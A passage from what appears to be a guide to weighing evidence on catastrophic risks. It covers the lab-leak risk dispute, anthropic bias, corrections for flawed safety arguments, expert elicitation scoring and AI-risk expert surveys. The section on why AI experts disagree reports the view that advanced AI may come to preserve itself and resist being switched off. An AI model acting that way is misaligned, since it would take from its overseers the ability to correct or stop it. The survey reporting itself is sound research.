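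Fouchier also wrongly took the absence of viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years to mean a rate below 1 in 2,044. By the rule of three, the upper bound is 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15% a year, which is close to the 0.2% estimate he was trying to lower. Lipsitch and Inglesby also point out that workers in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom had caught viruses from high-containment laboratories.

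The main weakness, though, is that the safeguards can fail together, like the two pumps. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine can't cut the overall chance of spread by more than a factor of ten, however well it works in the other nine cases. Three accidents at the CDC in 2014 show another way safeguards can fail together. In each, staff wrongly believed that material was harmless or free of a dangerous flu virus and moved it out of high containment to a second laboratory, where the first laboratory's precautions do little to protect workers.

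Fouchier's criticisms still have some merit. The CDC rate mixes many kinds of laboratory and pathogen, and few of those laboratories took his precautions. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the Accidental Laboratory Escape of Potential Pandemic Influenza Viruses*, note that none of the 11 infections reported across all containment levels spread to a second person. The 5% to 60% range applies to a virus that already spreads well among people, and a virus adapted to ferrets may not. Lipsitch and Inglesby accept this last point but think it lowers the risk only modestly. If one strain in four were dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter. The experiments would also be less useful for identifying which natural strains threaten a pandemic, which is one of the main reasons for doing them.

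Lipsitch and Inglesby also made an error. They estimated that such a pandemic would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people, and their *Erratum* (2015) changed this to 20 million to 1.6 billion. A reader could have caught the error by multiplying their lowest inputs, since 24% of 7 billion people infected and 1% of those dying comes to about 17 million deaths. The exchange appeared in a scientific journal, but as a guest editorial and letters, which journals often publish without full peer review. An assessor who classifies everything in a journal as a peer-reviewed study would miss this distinction.

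Some of the gap depends on the unit. Lipsitch and Inglesby also used a record from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, with 3 infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. With that figure, the two sides' estimates differ by a factor of about 2 billion. A government has to decide about the research as a whole, so neither unit gives it the figure it needs. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, took Fouchier's infection rate at face value and applied it to 30 laboratories over ten years. The chance of at least one infection was 0.03%, compared with 45% using the CDC rate.

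The government then paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, for a fuller assessment. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) takes Gryphon's results to imply a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in this research in the United States starts a pandemic. Klotz counted 15 laboratories under the funding pause. For 15 laboratories, Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate comes to roughly 0.15% to 1.5% a year, a little above Gryphon's range, while the bottom of Gryphon's range is about 40,000 times Fouchier's highest figure. This comparison is rough. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes the assessment's aim as measuring the change in risk compared with research on natural strains, so the total was not the main result.

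More modelling may not settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about what counts as evidence. Rozell reports that Fouchier set aside the CDC accidents partly because they hadn't caused infections, whereas his critics thought they showed that safety procedures fail. Gryphon's own analysts, Ritterson and Casagrande, later called for better data in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk of Laboratory Accidents* (2017). For an assessor, Fouchier's list of safeguards is useful evidence about what could lower the risk, but his final probability deserves very little weight.

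### Missing cases and near misses

The anthropic shadow, the part of the record that is missing because nobody could have survived to write it, can also undermine a safety argument. Particle physicists have argued that their experiments are safe because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on Earth for billions of years without destroying it. But observers can only live on planets that have survived, so they would see the same thing even if such collisions destroyed most planets. The Earth's survival therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

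Ord and colleagues describe how Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom avoided this problem by considering when the Earth formed. If natural disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would find themselves on planets that formed early, before a disaster could reach them. The Earth formed fairly late, and from this and other evidence Tegmark and Bostrom estimated the risk from particle accelerators at less than one in a trillion per year.

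This bias is strongest for events that would leave no observers. A pandemic that killed a third of humanity would leave many survivors to record it, so the absence of such pandemics in recent centuries is ordinary evidence of how rare they are, within the limits set by the rule of three.

Gordon Woo, whom Beard and colleagues discuss, suggests counting near misses as well when few disasters are on record. Suppose asteroids of a certain size hit the Earth with a probability of 0.4% a year. A century of records would then contain no impact about two times out of three, and an assessor who relied on impacts alone would often guess too low. A circle with ten times the Earth's radius has a hundred times the area, so, ignoring gravity, about 40 asteroids of that size should pass through it in the same century. Counting them gives a fairly good estimate of the 0.4%.

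Geometry can be used to convert near misses to hits here, but there is no similar method for nuclear crises. Someone who counts the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a near miss still has to judge whether its chance of ending in war was one in three or one in a hundred, and that judgement will change the estimate more than the count does. The crisis could have ended peacefully because of luck or because safeguards worked.

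### Allowing for a flawed argument

A study's probability assumes that the study is right. Ord and colleagues correct for this by adding the risk that remains if it is wrong:

P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a study gives a 2% chance of a severe solar storm in the next ten years. An assessor thinks the study has a 90% chance of being sound, and that the chance of a storm is 10% if the study is flawed. The corrected estimate is (0.9 × 2%) + (0.1 × 10%) = 1.8% + 1% = 2.8%.

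The correction is modest here because the original figure was not tiny. It is much larger in an example from Ord and colleagues, in which a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

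Doubt about a study nearly always raises an estimate as small as one in a billion, because the estimate has almost no room to fall. Doubt can lower a larger estimate, such as the one for the solar storm. If the chance of a storm given a flawed study were 0.5%, the corrected figure would be 1.85%, slightly below the original.

Applying the formula to Fouchier's estimate gives a much higher risk. An assessor might give his argument a 99% chance of being sound, which is generous, and use the lowest figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby, 0.01% per laboratory-year, for the case where it is unsound. The risk is then about one in a million per laboratory-year, more than 30,000 times Fouchier's upper figure. It would be almost the same whether he had calculated one in a billion or one in a trillion.

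Ord and colleagues split an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations to judge how likely it is to be sound. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The model behind the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, so the designers expected at most 8 megatons and got 15. Calculations can also go wrong, even when lives depend on them. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, and Ord and colleagues think one in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance that a risk analyst gets a simple calculation wrong.

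### The collider and the third estimate

Ord and colleagues discuss a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, which put the chance of the Earth being converted into "strange matter" below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3%, far higher than the estimated chance of disaster. The analysis did contain a flaw, because it ignored the fact that people can only observe a history in which they have survived. The collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this.

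The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider was better because it had several layers, so doubting one argument wasn't enough to reject its conclusion. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any microscopic black holes would evaporate, and that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, in which case the effects of cosmic rays would already have exposed the danger. If both arguments failed, the long lives of dense stars still showed that black holes dangerous to the Earth couldn't exist.

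Their paper gave no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned figures below 10^−40 in a talk. If their argument has even a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the total risk can be that low only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 10^−36. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of what happens if their own argument is wrong.

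Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths out of 6.5 billion people, the total probability of disaster has to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume a figure that low without a further argument.

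This third estimate is the weakest point of the method. If a safety argument is flawed, the experiment may still be safe, and the assessor has to fall back on what they would have believed without the argument. A physicist could reasonably say that 0.15% is far too high, because the disaster needs several speculative theories to be true at once. Someone else might say that nobody should be confident about physics that the machine was built to explore. The formula can't be used to settle this disagreement, but it shows that the disagreement matters more than the last ten zeros of a calculated probability.

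Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that dropping it is safe. They answer that without a plausible mechanism for disaster, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that the argument is wrong and the one in a billion report is right, the estimate is still about one in 10 million.

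Independent arguments reduce the risk of a shared mistake, as the layers of argument in the black-hole case did. Ord and colleagues also recommend splitting assessors into two teams, one to estimate the risk and one to try to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other. The influenza dispute in effect had two such teams, but they published separate estimates and never agreed on a joint one.

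### How published evidence goes out of date

A reliable study can still lose its relevance. The crater record will be nearly as useful to an assessor in fifty years as it is now, because the rate of asteroid impacts will hardly change in that time. A study of a new technology, however, may describe products that people have stopped using.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks resembling steps in building a virus. One group could use language models and the other had only the internet. About 5.2% of the language-model group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. Only nine people completed it in total, too few to rule out that the models had doubled a novice's chance of success.

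The trial ran in the summer of 2025 and was published the following February, by which time developers had released newer models. Suppose an assessor starts at 50% on the claim that language models double a novice's chance of success. If the assessor gives the trial a likelihood ratio of 0.4 for the models it tested, the probability falls to about 29%. For models released a year later, the ratio might be 0.8, because they could help a great deal even if the earlier ones didn't, and the probability would fall only to about 44%. These ratios are invented, but the second would move closer to 1 as models improved, even though the trial was randomised.

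Findings about *why* people failed should stay useful for longer. Improved written advice may not help novices much if they mostly failed because they lacked manual skill, but the next model could remove the obstacle if they failed because the advice was wrong.

### How much evidence AI policy should wait for

*Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that scientific understanding should guide AI rules, and that policy should help produce evidence faster. The case for a high standard of evidence is that rules based on speculation may target the wrong hazard, impose costs without benefit and be hard to repeal.

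In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that requiring a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. They compare demands for more evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' use of scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. The companies that build AI systems control much of the information that outsiders would need to show a danger. Casper and colleagues therefore want early rules that produce information, such as requirements to document systems and report incidents.

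Both papers support rules that reveal more evidence. Such rules are easier to justify under uncertainty than bans because they are useful whether the hazard is large or small. The harder disagreement is over burdensome restrictions on systems whose dangers nobody has demonstrated. Waiting for a trial like that of Hong and colleagues before each restriction would mean regulating models that developers have already replaced, but the alternative is to rely on weaker evidence, such as written tests of a model's knowledge, which may overstate what a beginner could do in a laboratory.

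A lack of published evidence of harm deserves weight only in proportion to the effort that went into looking for it. If researchers with full access had a 90% chance of finding a danger if it existed, and they found nothing, the likelihood ratio for the danger is about 0.1, assuming no false alarms. If limited access reduced that chance to 10%, the ratio is 0.9, and finding nothing is very weak evidence against the danger.

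## Eliciting and scoring expert judgement

When published studies can't settle a question, an assessor can ask specialists what they think. An expert survey gives the same questionnaire to many specialists, sometimes thousands, and averages or counts their answers. In a structured expert elicitation, the organisers define each quantity exactly, ask a small panel for probabilities and the reasons behind them, and decide in advance how to combine the answers.

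In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) list 49 structured elicitations, with panels of 4 to 21 experts. They advise against measuring uncertainty by mailing questionnaires to a large group. A survey can still show what a profession believes, but nobody checks whether the respondents understood the question or can handle probabilities.

### From the question to the combined answer

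Granger Morgan argued in 2014 that policymakers should use elicitation only when research and analysis won't give an adequate answer before they have to decide. His warning about questions on which nobody has real expertise also applies here.

The organisers then need to choose experts who know the subject and whose knowledge comes from different sources, because ten colleagues who trained in one laboratory and use the same model may add little more evidence than one of them would.

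The next step is to define the quantity. Experts asked "How likely is a severe pandemic?" could each imagine a different event. A better question is "What is the probability that a natural outbreak kills at least a billion people before 2100?", because someone could eventually check whether that happened. Cooke and colleagues suggest describing a thought experiment, meaning a measurement that is possible in principle but not in practice. They say that writing clear questions usually takes most of the effort in an elicitation.

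Even a clear question can get a useless first answer. Infectious disease specialists at first gave David Manheim flat denials, so he asked what would have to be true for the event to happen. A mailed questionnaire would have recorded the zeros without this follow-up. Interviewers should ask the same question when an expert answers "zero".

For a quantity such as sea-level rise, experts give a range as well as a best guess. An expert might answer 20, 50 and 120 centimetres for the 5%, 50% and 95% points, meaning a 5% chance that the true figure is below 20, an even chance that it is below 50 and a 5% chance that it is above 120. Interviewers often ask for the ends of the range first, because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

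Experts also record their reasons, so the assessor can see whether an opinion rests on studies already counted. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings and bring out evidence that only one person knew about. It can also lead junior experts to copy senior ones, so most procedures have everyone answer privately before the discussion.

Averaging experts' numbers can give a misleading result. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts, one 90% sure that a value is between 0 and 1 and the other 90% sure that it is between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which is just as narrow and which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities instead gives each original range at least a 45% chance.

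### Delphi, IDEA and the classical model

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer anonymously in writing, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own over one or more further rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the panel by reputation.

IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Each expert studies the question, then privately gives a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and their confidence that the range contains the truth. The panel discusses the answers with a facilitator, and each expert then answers again in private. The organisers convert the ranges to a common level of confidence before combining them. If an expert gives 10 to 30 with a best guess of 20 and is 60% confident, a simple conversion to 90% multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 1.5,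 giving a range of 5 to 35.

Roger Cooke devised the classical model in the 1980s. Its distinctive feature is that experts answer test questions from their own field as well as the questions the assessor cares about. The organisers know the true answers to the test questions or will soon learn them. Experts who do better on the test questions get more weight in the combined answer.

| | Delphi | IDEA | Classical model |
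|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Anonymous written summaries | Discussion between two private answers | Separate interviews or a supervised meeting |
| Test questions | Usually none | Optional | Essential |
| Combined answer | Median, mean or a measure of agreement | Usually an equal-weight average | Average weighted by test results |
| Main weakness | People may converge out of conformity or fatigue | Confident speakers may sway the group | Weights depend on a small number of questions |

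The three can overlap. Organisers can add test questions to an IDEA exercise, for example, and use them to set the weights.

### How the classical model scores an expert

The rule for an expert's weight is

weight = calibration score × information score,

or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.

Suppose an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% points for each of 20 test questions. The three points divide the possible answers to each question into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, these intervals should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, or for about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the 20 questions.

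The calibration score measures how far the expert's results are from this pattern. With s₁ to s₄ for the shares of true values that fell in each interval, and p₁ to p₄ for the expected shares, the distance between them is

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and, for N questions,

calibration score = P(χ² > 2ND).

Here χ² is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom, the standard measure of how far counts in four groups differ from their expected values by chance. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

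An expert whose intervals contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values has a distance of zero and a score of 1. An expert with 5 true values in each interval has shares of 0.25, so the distance D is about 0.51 and 2ND is about 20.4. A chi-square variable exceeds 20.4 about 0.014% of the time, so the score is about 0.0001.

| True values in the four intervals | Number outside the 90% range | Calibration score |
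|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 | 0.10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 0.0001 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The score falls slowly at first and then very fast. It also falls for experts who are too cautious, like the one in the last row, whose ranges always contained the true value. Even a perfectly calibrated expert will score below 0.05 about one time in twenty by chance.

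An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also includes an information score. This measures how much more concentrated the expert's probabilities are than an even spread over the whole scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, points at 20, 50 and 80 score about 0.23, and points closer together, at 35, 50 and 65, score about 0.79.

Suppose one expert always gives ranges like the wide one and has a calibration score of 0.62, while another always gives ranges like the narrow one and scores 0.10. Their weights are about 0.14 and 0.08, so the expert with the wider ranges gets nearly two-thirds of the combined weight. An expert with a calibration score of 0.0001 would get almost no weight, even with much narrower ranges. The organisers often choose whichever cut-off gives the combined answer the best score on the test questions, which can leave a single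 expert with all the weight.

### Whether performance weights work

Cooke and colleagues analysed 49 elicitations carried out since 2006, with 516 experts and 6,508 answers to test questions. Only 133 of the experts, about a quarter, had a calibration score above 0.05, so most gave ranges that didn't fit the facts of their own field. The best and worst calibration scores on a panel usually differed by a factor of 10,000 or more. This is strong evidence against taking an expert's stated range at face value.

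Weighting experts by their scores does not necessarily improve the combined answer. Weights will always look good on the questions used to set them, so Cooke and colleagues used about 80% of each panel's test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them, and repeated this for every possible split. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to set the weights on eight and check them on two. The performance-weighted answer had a higher combined score than the equal-weight answer in 42 of the 49 elicitations. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least that lopsided in favour of performance weighting would be about one in 5.5 million.

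Performance weights had the advantage because they produced narrower ranges. On calibration alone, equal weights did slightly better, with an average score of 0.54 compared with 0.43. Both are good scores, and for many purposes the extra precision is worth the small loss in calibration. But the ends of the range matter most in assessing a catastrophe, so a method that does better by narrowing the range is less attractive than the result of 42 out of 49 suggests.

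Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts' scores were due to chance. For each panel, they shuffled the answers at random among its members 1,000 times and scored the shuffled experts. The real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 cases, compared with the two or three expected by chance, so some experts are better calibrated than others.

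Critics such as Robert Winkler doubt that performance weights are superior. Cooke and colleagues reply that equal weighting assumes that experts are equally good, which the shuffling test refutes. But equal weighting does not require that assumption. Experts can differ while the test questions they answer are too few to show by how much, and in that case equal weights may still be the safer choice.

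The 2018 elicitation on ice sheets shows how unstable the weights can be. It had 20 experts and 16 test questions, so there were 560 ways to choose 13 questions for setting the weights. Only 8 of the 20 experts had weight in any version, and seven of those eight had all the weight in some versions and none in others. Cooke and colleagues conclude that their tests support performance weighting as a method, but don't validate the weights of any one panel.

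Cooke also invented the method he is testing. Others can repeat the analysis using the published scores, which gives some protection against bias, but he chose the measure of success. The combined score he used to compare the two methods is the same kind of score that the classical model uses to set its weights.

### What test questions can't test

The main obstacle is that experts who do well on test questions may not be good at judging something that has never happened, which is what the assessor wants to know about. Test questions need answers that someone can find out soon, so they are about ordinary events or past measurements. This problem is harder to fix than the number of questions.

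The out-of-sample tests show only that an expert who does well on some test questions tends to do well on others, because the questions used for checking are of the same kind as those used for setting the weights. As Cooke and colleagues acknowledge, testing directly whether good performance extends to the quantity of interest would require its value to become known shortly after the elicitation, which won't happen for a catastrophe.

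This problem is more serious for some hazards than for others. The classical model helped officials on the Caribbean island of Montserrat during an eruption that lasted from 1995 into the 2010s. An eruption that long gives experts repeated feedback on the volcano they are judging, so a test question about its recent behaviour is close to the question officials need answered. Experts judging the risk of an engineered pandemic have no comparable series of events to learn from.

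Ice sheets are an intermediate case. Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published the results of the 2018 elicitation in 2019. For a world about 5°C warmer, the experts' combined estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea level rise by 2100 had a median of 51 centimetres and a 95th percentile of 178 centimetres. The field has decades of measurements to draw test questions from, and the organisers spent more time agreeing on a good set of questions than writing them. But a rise of nearly two metres would require ice sheets to behave in ways that nobody has measured.

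The 178 centimetres is also the figure the test checks least. If an expert is calibrated, an average of 0.8 of the 16 true values will fall above the expert's 95% points. If each true value instead has a 10% chance of falling above the 95% point, the average is 1.6. Sixteen questions are too few to reliably tell these two experts apart, but a planner deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know which one gave the estimate.

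A bad test result is therefore more useful than a good one. An expert whose 90% ranges miss half the time on familiar facts is unlikely to do better on an unprecedented event, so an assessor has good reason to discount their confidence. An expert who passes has shown they can judge their own uncertainty, which is probably necessary for forecasting an unprecedented event but may not be enough. Test questions are better for screening out overconfident experts than for deciding that one of those who remain deserves nine times the weight of another.

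### The Delphi study of 272 AI experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of the experts completed all three rounds. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. In later rounds they saw how others had answered and why, and could change their answers.

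If organisations and governments carry on as they are, the average expert puts the chance of catastrophic harm above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
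| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

With "pragmatic" measures to reduce the risks, five of the 24 remained above 10% and all remained above 5%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the measures vague to avoid anchoring people on a budget, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

The definition of a catastrophe explains much of these startling numbers. An event counts if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage but killed fewer than 2,000 people. Treating $100 billion and a million deaths as equivalent implies a value of $100,000 per death, while American government agencies typically use more than $10 million.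 At that value, $100 billion is equivalent to fewer than 10,000 deaths.

Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They concede that the different kinds of harm at each level may not be equally severe. An expert who gave false information a 13% chance of causing a catastrophe could have been thinking of lost money, failed elections or mass death. The percentage doesn't show which, so it would be misleading to quote it as a 13% chance that false information kills a million people.

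Recruitment may also skew a panel towards concern, since Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer may be more concerned than those who don't. They sent 826 invitations through a database of experts and through referrals, and 163 of those invited (20%) completed the survey. About 109 others, or 40% of the panel, apparently came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks, where there is no record of how many people saw the invitation and ignored it. To qualify, people needed experience or publications in fields such as AI governance and risk, which people often enter because they are worried.

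Each estimate also came from fewer than 272 people. Experts rated only the risks they considered themselves qualified to judge, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. This sensibly avoids asking, for example, a privacy lawyer about bioweapons. But it also means that different groups rated different risks, so one risk may rank above another partly because its specialists worry more.

The repeated rounds may have prompted less reconsideration than a Delphi study is meant to. To save time, each new round started with an expert's earlier answers filled in. Someone who left an answer unchanged may have reconsidered it carefully or just clicked past it, so stable answers are weak evidence of settled views. Saeri and colleagues report averages for the probabilities but no test of consensus, and they found that experts differed sharply on how likely the worst outcomes were.

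The 18 figures can't be combined as if the risks were independent, because the risks overlap and have common causes. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that period would be 85%. The experts never estimated that combined chance.

Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The experts weren't given test questions, so an assessor can't tell whether their 20% forecasts come true 20% of the time or 2% of the time. The 95% intervals show only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, who could all share the same mistake. The study is good evidence that people who work on AI risk consider many kinds of large harm plausible within five years, but much weaker evidence that any one of them has a 20% chance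 of happening.

### Wording and response in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports the newest survey, appeared in September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old, a long time in this field.

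Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports that the median survey respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18.3%. The median in the survey's 2023 edition was 5%.

The newest edition also asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2042. Other respondents gave a 50% chance that automating every occupation will be possible by 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the two dates are 56 years apart. Definitions may explain part of the gap, but a similar gap appeared in 2023, when the dates were 2047 and 2116.

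An assessor who saw only one of these questions would get a very different idea of what researchers expect. AI Impacts deserves credit for asking both. It assigns different wordings to respondents at random, so differences between the answers come from the wording rather than from who answered.

Answers to the extinction question vary less with wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which describes the method, reports that the three versions asked in 2023 each had a median of 5% or 10%. The version that named human inability to control AI systems as the cause had the 10% median, even though extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. The rise from 5% to 10% between the survey's two latest editions is no larger than this difference between wordings, so by itself it is weak evidence that researchers became twice as worried.

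People's answers also depend on whether the question mentions the risk. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. A person can believe in a 10% chance of disaster and worry more about other things, so this result is compatible with the answers researchers give when asked about the risk directly. Still, a newspaper could use the direct answers to report that half of researchers fear extinction, and the open-ended ones to report that hardly any do.

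For the newest edition of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues, and 2,052 answered, about 10%. Removing people it had invited by mistake left 1,580. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would overstate how worried researchers are.

AI Impacts has done more than most to limit selection bias in its surveys. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it paid respondents. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because they objected to the extinction questions. Other biases would lower the survey's risk estimates. People who took their first degree in Asia responded less often than average in 2023, and those who did respond gave higher risks.

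The best evidence against a large selection bias is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5% in 2023. Fear of AI probably didn't draw these people to the survey. However, their answers are poor evidence about the hazard because they had thought so little about the subject, and publishing on image recognition doesn't make someone an expert on it.

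A rough calculation shows how much selective response could matter. In the newest edition, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If such people were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up about 34% of the researchers invited, or about 26% if they were three times as likely. The median would fall below 10% in either case, but a large minority of the field would still think the risk was serious.

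A less careful sample can be much further off. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from the 2023 survey, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend and partly to changes in the wording, answer format and date. Selection can also favour optimists, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may contain too many researchers with high hopes for what their field can achieve. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also under-represented, since those companies now publish less.

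Some respondents may also write 5% to mean "very unlikely" and be equally willing to write 0.01%. In an elicitation, an interviewer could ask whether they consider the event as likely as drawing one marked ball from 20. A 15-minute questionnaire covering dozens of topics can't do this. AI Impacts treats the survey's numbers as rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. The clearest use of these numbers is to refute the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about it.

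### Why AI experts disagree

Researchers' estimates differ widely around the average. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Hanania cites a December 2024 survey, evidently the AI Impacts one, in which the median estimate of the risk was 10%. A quarter of researchers put it at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so a non-expert has no consensus to defer to.

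Experts disagree even about sharply defined events, so vague wording explains only part of the spread. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that its users control, and tends to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group sees advanced AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself and resist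 control.

The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety research. Overall, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that experts need a better grounding in such concepts. That would follow if learning about the arguments made people worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about them. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so a sceptic could similarly argue that they were worried because they lacked that knowledge.

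The sample is too small to settle this. Only about a tenth of respondents, no more than a dozen people, were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme. Field's study is more useful for showing where the two groups disagree. Academics were close to neutral on average about the claim that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while safety researchers strongly disagreed with it. Researchers can test this claim experimentally because it is about how systems behave.

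A structured elicitation could split the question into steps to find where experts disagree. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 25%. If asked separately about an AI system that people couldn't switch off, both might say it would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The first expert must then think the chance of such a system is 2%, and the second must think it is 50%. They disagree only about whether people will keep the ability to switch these systems off, and evidence on that would be more useful to an assessor than many more answers to the original question.

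## Reading institutional reports

Institutional reports are grouped by who publishes them, and their methods vary. *The Risk Landscape Chart*, from the World Academy of Art and Science, lists 37 reports and 11 books that each cover many global risks. One of the reports is a poll of 147,000 people, and another gives the views of a consultancy's own staff. An assessor who gave every report on the list the same weight would treat a poll, an in-house opinion and a literature review as equally good evidence.

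The chart's methods column is sometimes wrong, so readers have to check the method in the report itself. The column describes RAND's assessment as "expert assessment and analysis", although Willis and colleagues searched research databases by keyword and summarised what they found. It also describes both the 2025 and 2026 World Economic Forum surveys as covering "900+ global experts", although the Forum reported more than 1,300 respondents for 2026.

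The table compares RAND's assessment with four other reports. The IPCC, a United Nations body, assesses climate research. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* is the public version of a classified assessment. The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting in Davos, publishes the *Global Risks Report 2026*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of a series of government summits on AI.

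| Report | Authors | Evidence | How they express uncertainty | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC assessments | Hundreds of unpaid scientists, mostly nominated by governments | Published research, mostly peer-reviewed | Fixed scales for confidence and likelihood | Outside experts and governments, over several drafts |
| UK National Risk Register | Officials in the department responsible for each risk | Data, models, intelligence and expert advice, much of it unpublished | Probability bands, with a confidence rating | Panels from industry, charities, universities and government |
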